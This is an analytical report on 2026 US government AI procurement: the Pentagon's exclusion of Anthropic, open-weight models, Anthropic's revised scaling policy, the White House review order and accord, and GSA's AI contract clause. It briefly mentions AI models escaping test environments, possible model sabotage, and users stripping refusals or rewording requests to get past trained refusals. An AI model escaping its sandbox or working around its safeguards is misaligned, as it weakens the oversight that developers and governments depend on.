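The startup Reflection makes powerful open-source AI, according to DW. Michael called open-source suppliers a new effort for the department. The more exact term is open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its responses. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, copy it and retrain it.

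The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse some requests before release, but users can remove many of those refusals, as EdgeRunner did when it built a military model on a free OpenAI model. A license can prohibit certain uses, but the developer cannot see them, block them or take the model back. Anthropic could not do those things with Claude Gov either, but the Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation to get the next Claude, whereas it can download the next open-weight model as soon as the developer publishes it.

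The Pentagon can keep a copy of the model that no company can change or withdraw, which addresses its stated fear about Anthropic better than any contract clause could. But the developer's influence largely ends on the day of release, which is a drawback for anyone relying on vendors to restrain the military.

### Senator Warren's questions

On July 6 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Hegseth ten questions about the agreements. She asked for the full contracts, including changes the parties had proposed during negotiations, and for the safeguards covering mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. She asked whether the terms were identical for all eight companies, how they differed from xAI's February terms, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February 28. She also asked whether the contracts allowed "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", the gap that critics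 had found in OpenAI's amendment.

Perhaps her most useful question was whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it did not offer Anthropic. OpenAI's surveillance amendment is some evidence that it had. If so, the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic would look less like a principle about lawful use and more like a dispute with one company.

Warren asked why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She also asked whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives, though she did not allege that they had. Finally, she asked how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different vendors' models for a given task. The announcement had cited 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in five months as evidence of success but gave no error rates.

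She set a deadline of July 20. It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

In her letter, she also accuses the Pentagon of using the new deals to pressure Anthropic, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push the company to drop its reservations. Michael gave a different reason on the day of the announcement, telling CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Both motives are plausible, and the same agreements would serve both. In February, one person in the dispute, apparently an official, had acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers. Anthropic's treatment was therefore a warning to its rivals, whose agreements with the Pentagon then weakened Anthropic's position.

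### Removing Claude during a war

Hegseth's six-month phase-out was meant to let Anthropic hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Scot Scoop, a high school newspaper, reported that an internal memorandum set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude from military systems. The newspaper is a weak source for the exact figure, but 180 days is consistent with the announced six months.

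The United States was soon at war with Iran, and its forces kept using Claude. Trump's order allowed this during the phase-out, though some headlines presented it as defiance of the ban. Accounts differ on what Claude did. Michael told CBS News that the department relied on it for tasks such as synthesizing documents and improving logistics (TechRepublic, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Sources told the Washington Post that Claude was a key part of the campaign because it was embedded in Palantir's Maven software, which was supplying real-time targeting and ranking targets (Capital Brief). The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" (The Intercept). Michael's examples may be accurate, but they leave out targeting, the most consequential use.

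Anthropic's red lines probably did not prohibit any of this, since a ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not cover a model that proposes targets for officers to approve. US forces had earlier used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns after the raid, which Anthropic denied. Anthropic had the firmest published limits of any vendor, but it was still supplying a model for combat operations, and its two exceptions left most military uses open.

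On March 17, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Other parts of the military moved sooner. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven.

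The Pentagon also ordered contractors to disclose how much they relied on Anthropic and to start phasing it out, according to a March report carried by WDEZ. Officials and contractors had to choose between moving quickly to a rival and leaving Claude in a way that let them return if the Pentagon changed its mind. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline.

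On September 10, two weeks after the six months ended, Michael said that the remaining tenth of the classified work would move by the end of the month. He told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. Michael did not explain what he was counting, and he had reason to say the switch was going well. If he was roughly right, the Pentagon missed its deadline but beat outside estimates of a year or longer. It is unclear whether the last tenth moved on time.

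The administration was still divided over Anthropic that month. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the company's exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Why dependence gave Anthropic so little leverage

In February Anthropic seemed to be in a strong bargaining position because Claude would be hard to replace. One official conceded that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Another said that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive.

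Anthropic could not switch off the copies of Claude Gov already installed, so the military could keep using them while rivals prepared to take over. Withholding new models and technical help would have risked the penalties Trump had threatened. In any case, Amodei did not try to use the war as leverage. He said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Fortune (2026).

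That was the responsible choice, and it left most of the burden of switching to the Pentagon's own staff. Besides connecting a new model to existing software, people have to test it on each task and learn where it fails. WDEZ reported that developers who had built agents on Claude to sift through vast amounts of data were frustrated at losing them.

The Pentagon accepted those drawbacks to remove two restrictions that, by its own account, did not interfere with anything it was doing. The decision makes more sense if officials expected to negotiate with AI companies for years and wanted to establish that a vendor could not keep such a restriction. If Claude was the only issue, the Pentagon seems to have given up more than it gained. Officials also reduced their future dependence on any one model. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because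 the leading model may change every month.

A vendor can therefore use a customer's dependence as leverage only before the customer has a second supplier. Anthropic's restrictions had been in its terms from the start, which was the best time to set them, but they lasted only until the Pentagon had another company willing to sign.

### Three vendors and one contract

An example shows why one vendor's acceptance puts pressure on the others. Suppose three vendors have equally good models and the same limit on surveillance, and the Pentagon has one $90 million contract to award. It chooses at random among the vendors that drop the limit. If none do, it accepts the limit and chooses at random among all three.

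Keeping the limit also benefits each vendor, since it may help retain staff, reassure customers or satisfy the executives' convictions. If this benefit is worth $20 million whether or not the vendor wins the contract, a vendor can expect the following payoffs.

| What the other two do | If it keeps the limit | If it drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | $50 million | $90 million |
| One keeps it, one drops it | $20 million | $45 million |
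| Both drop it | $20 million | $30 million |

If all three keep the limit, each can expect $50 million, made up of the $20 million and a one-in-three chance of the $90 million contract, worth $30 million on average. But each does better by dropping the limit, whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all three drop the limit and can expect $30 million each instead of $50 million. The Pentagon spends $90 million either way.

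Now suppose one vendor values its limit at $35 million. That vendor does better by keeping it, because it could expect only $30 million from the contract, but the other two still drop theirs. Anthropic is in a similar position. Its refusal preserves its own limit, but the Pentagon still gets a model without one.

Punishing a vendor for refusing changes the result again. If exclusion costs the third vendor $10 million in other business, keeping the limit is worth only $25 million, and the vendor should give in. The real amounts were far more lopsided. The government had committed about $2 million to Anthropic's prototype agreement, while the company estimated that exclusion put billions in revenue at risk. Anthropic refused anyway, so it must have cared far more about the restrictions than about the contract, or expected the courts to undo most of the damage.

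The example is too simple in some ways. The Pentagon signed with several vendors instead of one, though the averages are the same if it splits the money equally among those that accept. The value of a limit can also change after a vendor signs, as it did for OpenAI when a backlash led it to seek the surveillance amendment. A public reaction can discourage a vendor from dropping a limit, but to keep doing so it has to last as long as the contract.

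The models also differed in quality, and a vendor with a large enough lead could keep its limit. The National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos despite the exclusion, which suggests that officials will tolerate a vendor they distrust when it has something its rivals lack. But such a lead is hard to hold, and most military work does not need the best model.

### What would change the incentive

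The vendors could agree to keep the limit, but each would gain by breaking the agreement, and xAI had shown no interest in making one. Competitors that jointly refuse to sell except on certain terms also risk an antitrust case, which is a particular worry for a company like Google that is already fighting several.

Removing the punishment would help a vendor that cares strongly about its limit. In October, seventeen former national security officials, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, made a related argument when they asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case. They warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" and let any administration punish a company that fell out of favor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). A win for Anthropic would make refusal safer, but the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. In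 the example, the third vendor would therefore keep its limit, while the other two would still drop theirs.

A law requiring the surveillance limit in all such contracts would do more. Each vendor in the example could then expect $50 million, and none could win business by dropping the limit. Vendors that sincerely want a limit therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for such a law, and their willingness to do so is a better test of sincerity than a published red line.

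The rule would work best if it restricted what the government may do with AI, regardless of who supplies the model. Otherwise the Pentagon could use an open-weight model whose developer cannot control how it is used. An agreement among OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic would fail for the same reason once a downloadable model was good enough for the job.

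## Company safety frameworks and the White House accord

The limits Hegseth wanted removed mostly concern how customers use a finished model. AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test their most capable models and what they will do if the models prove dangerous. Anthropic weakened the main promise in its framework on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum and three days before the Pentagon's deadline.

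### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its rules required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model became dangerous enough, for example by being able to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level.

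In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It spelled out the pause for one case, when a model in training became as capable as one that needed a security level called ASL-3: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

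Even then, Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might make an exception to the promise and lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor with such a model can show that the model's risks are contained. In the second case, Anthropic will match their precautions before continuing.

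Suppose Anthropic and a rival are each a few months from a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and neither can protect its model from theft by a foreign government. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop or invoke the footnote. The new policy lets it continue, but it must publish its risk assessment. If its case for continuing depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, must also approve.

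Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. It had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, which largely dealt with the one case where its promise to pause was explicit. It dropped a promise to stop at higher levels, for which it had never fully defined the safeguards. It also took on new duties, including risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, outside review of those reports.

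On April 2, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy's update page that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8, the company goes a little further and states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy does not list. No one outside Anthropic could prove that it had not strongly considered a pause.

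### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing the change. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, for example, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models arrive before such trials end. Second, it blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". Third, it said one developer might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that judged the strictest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. Three days after the post, Hegseth announced that he was excluding Anthropic as a security risk.

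Elsewhere the company put more weight on competition. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much, and ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot keep one.

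Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and that its board had the power to amend it. But the footnote in the old version supports the critics' case. Anthropic had already allowed for a reckless rival, yet it removed its promise before one appeared. In version 3.0 it described a world in which a careful developer stops while others press ahead, and conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". It acted because it expected the promise to become too burdensome. Removing the promise openly was at least better than defining the higher safeguards so loosely that any company could meet them, an option Anthropic says it rejected.

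### What the timing can show

The ultimatum itself almost certainly did not cause the change. Version 3.0 is a complete rewrite that needed board approval, and it was released with a safety roadmap and a first risk report. Anthropic could not have produced all of that on the day of the meeting. But Pentagon pressure had been building since the fall of 2025, so the dates do not rule out that this earlier pressure contributed.

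There is little other evidence of a link. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its explanation, and none of the Pentagon's known demands concerned pausing development. Two days later, Amodei refused Hegseth's demands. A company trying to placate Hegseth would be unlikely to refuse them and give up something he had not requested.

A better-documented cause is that the old rules were about to constrain Anthropic more. On February 10 the company reported that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had passed the next research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed this threshold. The one after that would have required security against theft by governments, which Anthropic doubted it could achieve alone.

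The administration may still have contributed indirectly by opposing the regulation that would have bound Anthropic's rivals. That would make the change partly a result of federal AI policy, but not of the dispute over military use.

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. It is unclear whether either company changed its framework in early 2026. In April 2025, nine months before Hegseth's strategy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google removed its excluded applications in February 2025, but these concerned the uses of AI, not the testing of dangerous models.

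xAI revised its framework in June 2026, four months after accepting the Pentagon's terms, and its new recognition of harm to fundamental rights made the framework broader. So Anthropic loosened its framework while resisting the Pentagon, and xAI widened one part of its framework after giving way. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they give no support to the idea that military pressure was loosening the frameworks.

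### Whether the frameworks cover military versions

Anthropic's old policy covered models like Claude Gov in principle. If a model needed the ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the company could give "trusted users" a version with fewer safeguards only if other controls, such as user vetting and logging, provided equivalent assurance. It also had to document how a model would meet the standard on a partner's systems. Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than the commercial model and runs on servers that Anthropic cannot access, so both rules seem relevant. It is unclear whether Anthropic applied them.

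The reporting duties in version 3.0 apply less clearly to military models. Anthropic must report on "all publicly deployed models" and on models it uses internally if they pose significant additional risks. Claude Gov is not public, and "internally deployed" would be an odd description of a model on a classified network. Version 3.4 has the same gap. On its update page, Anthropic describes the reports as covering "all our deployed models", which would include Claude Gov, but the policy is narrower. Anthropic can also redact a report to comply with national security restrictions or a contract.

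This amounts to an omission rather than an explicit exemption. The official in charge of the policy must still review major contracts for consistency with it, which should include any with the Pentagon.

The omission may not matter much for some dangers. A government version probably contains about as much knowledge of biology as the public model it came from, so a report on the public model would cover most of the biological risk. But that report would miss changes in behavior like those in EdgeRunner's altered model. Anthropic expects that governments may eventually rely on AI systems so heavily that sabotage by a model could contribute to a global catastrophe, but its reports do not clearly cover the models those governments would rely on.

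The frameworks would not protect the two red lines in any case. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and leaves other harms largely to its usage policy. xAI's framework also contains little about lawful military use. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or xAI applies its framework separately to the model versions it sells to the military.

### The June order and the export controls

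While Hegseth was removing limits on use, the White House began asking to see powerful models before their public release. The main reason was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software unusually quickly and that the company at first withheld from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on May 5 that the administration, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper. That month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024.

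On June 2 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said Trump put off signing the stricter version after objections from industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks.

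The order also told Hegseth to prioritize the cyber defense of his department's own systems within 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The law firm's summary does not mention any review of the models the Pentagon buys.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them until July 1. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called this use of export controls unprecedented. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, but a company that sells a model over the internet cannot easily keep out every foreign user, so the controls can also block its release at home. After that, developers had good reason to doubt that the "voluntary" review was optional.

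The government had a plausible security reason for acting, because Anthropic had an unusually capable hacking model. It also let both models return after 19 days, while the Pentagon's exclusion has lasted far longer. The action therefore may not have been a second punishment of the company.

The administration reportedly finished the review framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release it, arguing that the government should develop such rules transparently (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without the text, it is hard to know whether the review covers a version of a model built only for the military. Such a version could qualify, because the definition of a covered model depends on its capabilities. The review is more likely to affect military versions indirectly. If Commerce finds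 a fault in a commercial model before release, the developer can correct it before building a military version from the same model.

### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI, is a two-page voluntary agreement that Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team confirm that these controls work. An outside auditor should test the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems.

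The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies met with the White House's AI task force. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported the following deadlines.

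| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check whether the company is complying |

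The audit itself has no deadline, so a company can meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as three instructions: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The accord may change little at Anthropic, which had already promised yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures. It is a bigger change for SpaceX's xAI, given the missing safety report for Grok 4.

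Amodei signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems. Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against the company, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the December meeting. He can therefore press Anthropic to strengthen its controls while his department refuses to use its models.

Mascellino's account of the accord does not mention military versions or an exemption for them. Supplying a model to the Pentagon is a form of deployment, so the commitments ought to apply, but an auditor would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission to examine a model on a classified network. Auditing the military version before delivery would be much easier, but none of the published deadlines requires it.

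### Fewer limits on use, more checks on development

Both policies give the government more say and companies less, so they are less contradictory than they look. Rejecting usage limits removes restrictions on the government as a customer. Checking models before release restricts what companies can give everyone else, including foreign hackers, and lets officials see the models first. The combination makes sense for an administration that trusts itself with powerful AI more than it trusts companies or the public, but it is worrying for anyone whose main fear is misuse by the government.

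The administration may also have had no single plan. Hegseth was fighting over a contract, while Commerce and the White House were reacting to Mythos and later to models that escaped their tests. The administration was also usually more flexible about development. It cut the proposed review period by two-thirds and attached no legal penalty to the accord, but it would not accept Anthropic's two exceptions. The export controls are the clear case where it imposed a restriction on a release.

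The two policies' timelines are mostly compatible. If Commerce gets a model 30 days before its public release and the military receives it within 30 days afterward, officials have up to 60 days to find problems. A company can postpone a release to fix a fault without missing Hegseth's target, because his 30-day period starts only at public release. The target is harder to meet when the public version is ready but the military version needs more time.

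The policies conflict more directly over restrictions built into a model. Under the accord, companies should control biological and chemical risks, which a vendor might do by training a model to refuse certain questions. A military laboratory could see these refusals as a defect, and the D.C. Circuit counted trained restrictions against Anthropic. A separate version for vetted users could satisfy both demands, though outsiders would have trouble inspecting it.

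Fixing deployed models is the hardest problem. Suppose an auditor finds that a model sometimes ignores its instructions during long tasks, and a version of it is running on a classified network. Under the accord, the company should fix the fault, but Trump's June 5 memorandum bars it from disabling or materially changing the military system without the government's approval. The company could correct its public model at once, while the military version would keep the fault until the Pentagon agreed to a replacement. The contract could address this by setting a deadline for decisions on urgent safety fixes and requiring that users be told about the fault in the meantime.

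## The civilian contract clause and the bills in Congress

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's civilian buyer, proposed terms for AI much like those Hegseth wanted for the Pentagon. It dropped the most important terms in June after companies objected. Some members of Congress instead wanted a law limiting what the government may do with AI. Either approach would replace much of the bargaining between agencies and individual vendors with one rule.

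### The March draft

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was a nine-page draft of a new contract clause, 552.239-7001. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Under the draft, the contractor would grant the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

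The rule on refusals went further than Hegseth's clause, which concerns what a vendor permits, not what its model does. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) interpreted the rule as restricting filters and other guardrails that go beyond what the law requires. Few laws require an AI filter, so under that interpretation the rule would have restricted most filters.

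But GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request, but could apparently have left a trained refusal in place. Vendors that cared about a limit therefore had a reason to train it into the model. Training is less reliable than a filter and harder to adjust for one customer, so the draft might have left agencies with cruder refusals than before.

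GSA also wrote that its clause would override any conflicting policy of the contractor or the AI developer, including usage policies. It declared the clause part of the schedule of supplies and services, which comes first in the standard order of precedence when documents in a commercial purchase conflict.

The draft would have reached developers that had never signed a government contract. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, even though it uses the provider's model under a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. If the provider kept its usage policy, the company would be in breach and would have to find another provider or give up the sale. Enough customers in that position would put pressure on the provider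 to change its policy.

Other provisions, though sensible privacy rules for tax or medical records, would have left a vendor with little chance of learning that an agency was misusing its model for surveillance. They would have let vendor staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident. They would also have barred vendors from using the data to inform "business decisions", which might include a decision to stop supplying an agency.

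The draft still allowed the agency and contractor to negotiate changes, order by order, to the paragraph containing the license and the refusal rule. A leading AI company might have obtained an exception that way, but the 200-person company probably could not have.

GSA released the draft on March 6, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, and several law firms linked it to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) noted that GSA had just removed Anthropic from its contract programs and that the clause seemed to follow from the same events. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) made a similar connection. However, the text bears a February date, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) dates the first version to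 January, so GSA may well have started from Hegseth's January strategy rather than from the break with Anthropic.

### What survived into the final clause

GSA took comments on the draft until April 3 and published a heavily revised version on June 17. The new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", was a better description of the reduced clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision would limit the government's use of a model to the purposes of the particular contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reported that GSA had also removed the ban on policy-based refusals.

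GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license but wanted a clearer scope and a phased timetable. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Most of the reported objections from large companies concerned open-source models, data ownership and political neutrality, because GSA had already given way on usage limits. It is hard to tell whether vendors had defended their safety commitments or mainly their standard commercial terms, because an irrevocable license for unspecified purposes would worry even a software company with no safety commitments.

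The final version appeared on September 28 and took effect on October 19. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use the clause as policy before completing formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert. The formal rule still has no date and will involve another round of public comment.

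GSA kept the provision that its clause overrides conflicting vendor policies, but this matters less without the "any lawful" license because a usage policy has less to conflict with. A vendor must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

Officials can still pressure a vendor over its model's behavior. They can test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that she did not know exactly what "ideological content" meant and that officials could use it as a pretext for rejecting a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left an official "a little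 bit of room" to coerce a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts. Tillipman, who had criticized the neutrality rules as unworkable, responded to the removal of most of them with the "Hallelujah" quoted in Will's headline.

Eight days after the clause took effect, GSA expanded its government-wide agreement with Anthropic, whose models it had suspended in February. Agencies get a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). It is unclear which usage limits apply under the expanded agreement, but civilian buyers evidently no longer see Anthropic's red lines as a reason to avoid it.

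### Who could refuse a search of citizens' records

Suppose a civilian agency that pays housing benefits suspects fraud. It buys a year of phone location records covering a whole state and asks a model to list every recipient who seems to sleep somewhere other than their registered address. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but the model would have to work out where very large numbers of people sleep, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

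The agency's own lawyers and privacy officers could object first. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records about individuals and requires them to publish notices of the databases they keep. But it doesn't clearly prohibit this search if the agency has published the right notice, and courts haven't settled whether the Fourth Amendment limits purchases of location data.

Under the March draft, the AI developer could have objected only that the search was unlawful, and the agency would have disagreed. The developer could not have relied on its usage policy or on a filter. The model might still have refused because of its training, but an employee could probably have avoided a refusal by replacing the names with numbers and asking for mismatched addresses.

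Under the June license terms, the answer depends on what the agency bought. If it ordered a tool for summarizing letters, the vendor can say that the search falls outside the contract. If it ordered fraud detection, the vendor can no longer make that argument, and GSA's clause would probably override a usage policy against mass surveillance. A filter built into the commercial product is more likely to survive, since the government is entitled only to features the vendor already sells. The vendor can also decline to bid, which may be its most dependable protection under either version.

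A law could settle the matter by requiring a warrant before any agency analyzes purchased location records.

| Who might say no | March draft | June license terms | Law requiring a warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor, after signing | Only by arguing that the search is unlawful | Also if the search is outside the contract or the product's features | Yes, if there is no warrant |
| Agency lawyers | On existing privacy law | On existing privacy law | They must, if there is no warrant |
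| A judge | Only if somebody sues | Only if somebody sues | Before the search begins |

To get a warrant, the government has to say what it is looking for and give reasons to suspect it. No judge could properly issue one for a whole state, so the agency would have to start with recipients it already had grounds to suspect, and it would catch less fraud. Legislators are better placed than a software company to decide whether to accept that drawback.

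The law would also change existing contracts without renegotiation. A vendor that has accepted "any lawful use" has agreed only to lawful uses, so each new prohibition narrows what the government can demand from every such vendor.

### The bills and the annual defense act

The bill closest to Anthropic's two restrictions is the AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. The bill covers the Pentagon, so it would not apply to the housing agency. It is unclear whether the bill has moved beyond introduction. In late April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI, and the bill will lapse if it has not become law when the new Congress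 convenes in January 2027.

Congress has come closer to restricting purchased data. Senator Ron Wyden's data-broker bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, was first introduced in 2021 and passed the House in 2024, but died in the Senate. It applied to law enforcement and intelligence agencies, so it might not have covered a benefits office, though it probably would have covered the investigators the office would pass its list to. In 2023 the House added a limit on military purchases of Americans' data to its version of the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

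That annual bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, is the most likely route for any limit on military AI, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. So far, Congress has mostly used it to demand information about autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon has rewritten the directive as Trump ordered in June, the committees should therefore know about the change even if it isn't public.

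Arms Control Today reported that a Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. It is unclear whether the final act for fiscal 2027 will include them. Leaders of the two chambers usually settle the final version in private, and they can drop a provision that either chamber has passed, as they did with the limit on data purchases.

The use of supply chain powers against American companies may be the easiest problem to fix by law. Congress could state that openly disclosed contract terms are not "manipulation", or require notice before any exclusion that does not involve a foreign adversary. Either change would make it safer for vendors to refuse a clause. It would also address the concern in Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* that contractors will keep quiet about disputes with the department. It is unclear whether any such bill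 has advanced.

### The case for limits in statute

Supporters of a statute can point out that it binds the government whichever vendor it uses, so no company can win a contract by dropping a limit. Legislators also have to vote on the wording in public, whereas much of OpenAI's contract is still secret.

A statute also lasts longer than an order or a directive. In 2009, President Barack Obama issued an executive order restricting interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, and Congress put that restriction into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016. Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, but when he took office in 2017 he could no longer lawfully do so by executive order. Congress could do the same with Directive 3000.09, for example by making the senior review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement.

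Congress moves more slowly than GSA, which published two drafts and a final clause in under seven months. The bill on purchased data is more than five years old. An AI law passed in 2027 could describe systems nobody uses by 2030. This is a good argument against regulating particular techniques by law, but a much weaker one against limiting what the government may learn about its citizens, because the harm is the same whichever model does the searching.

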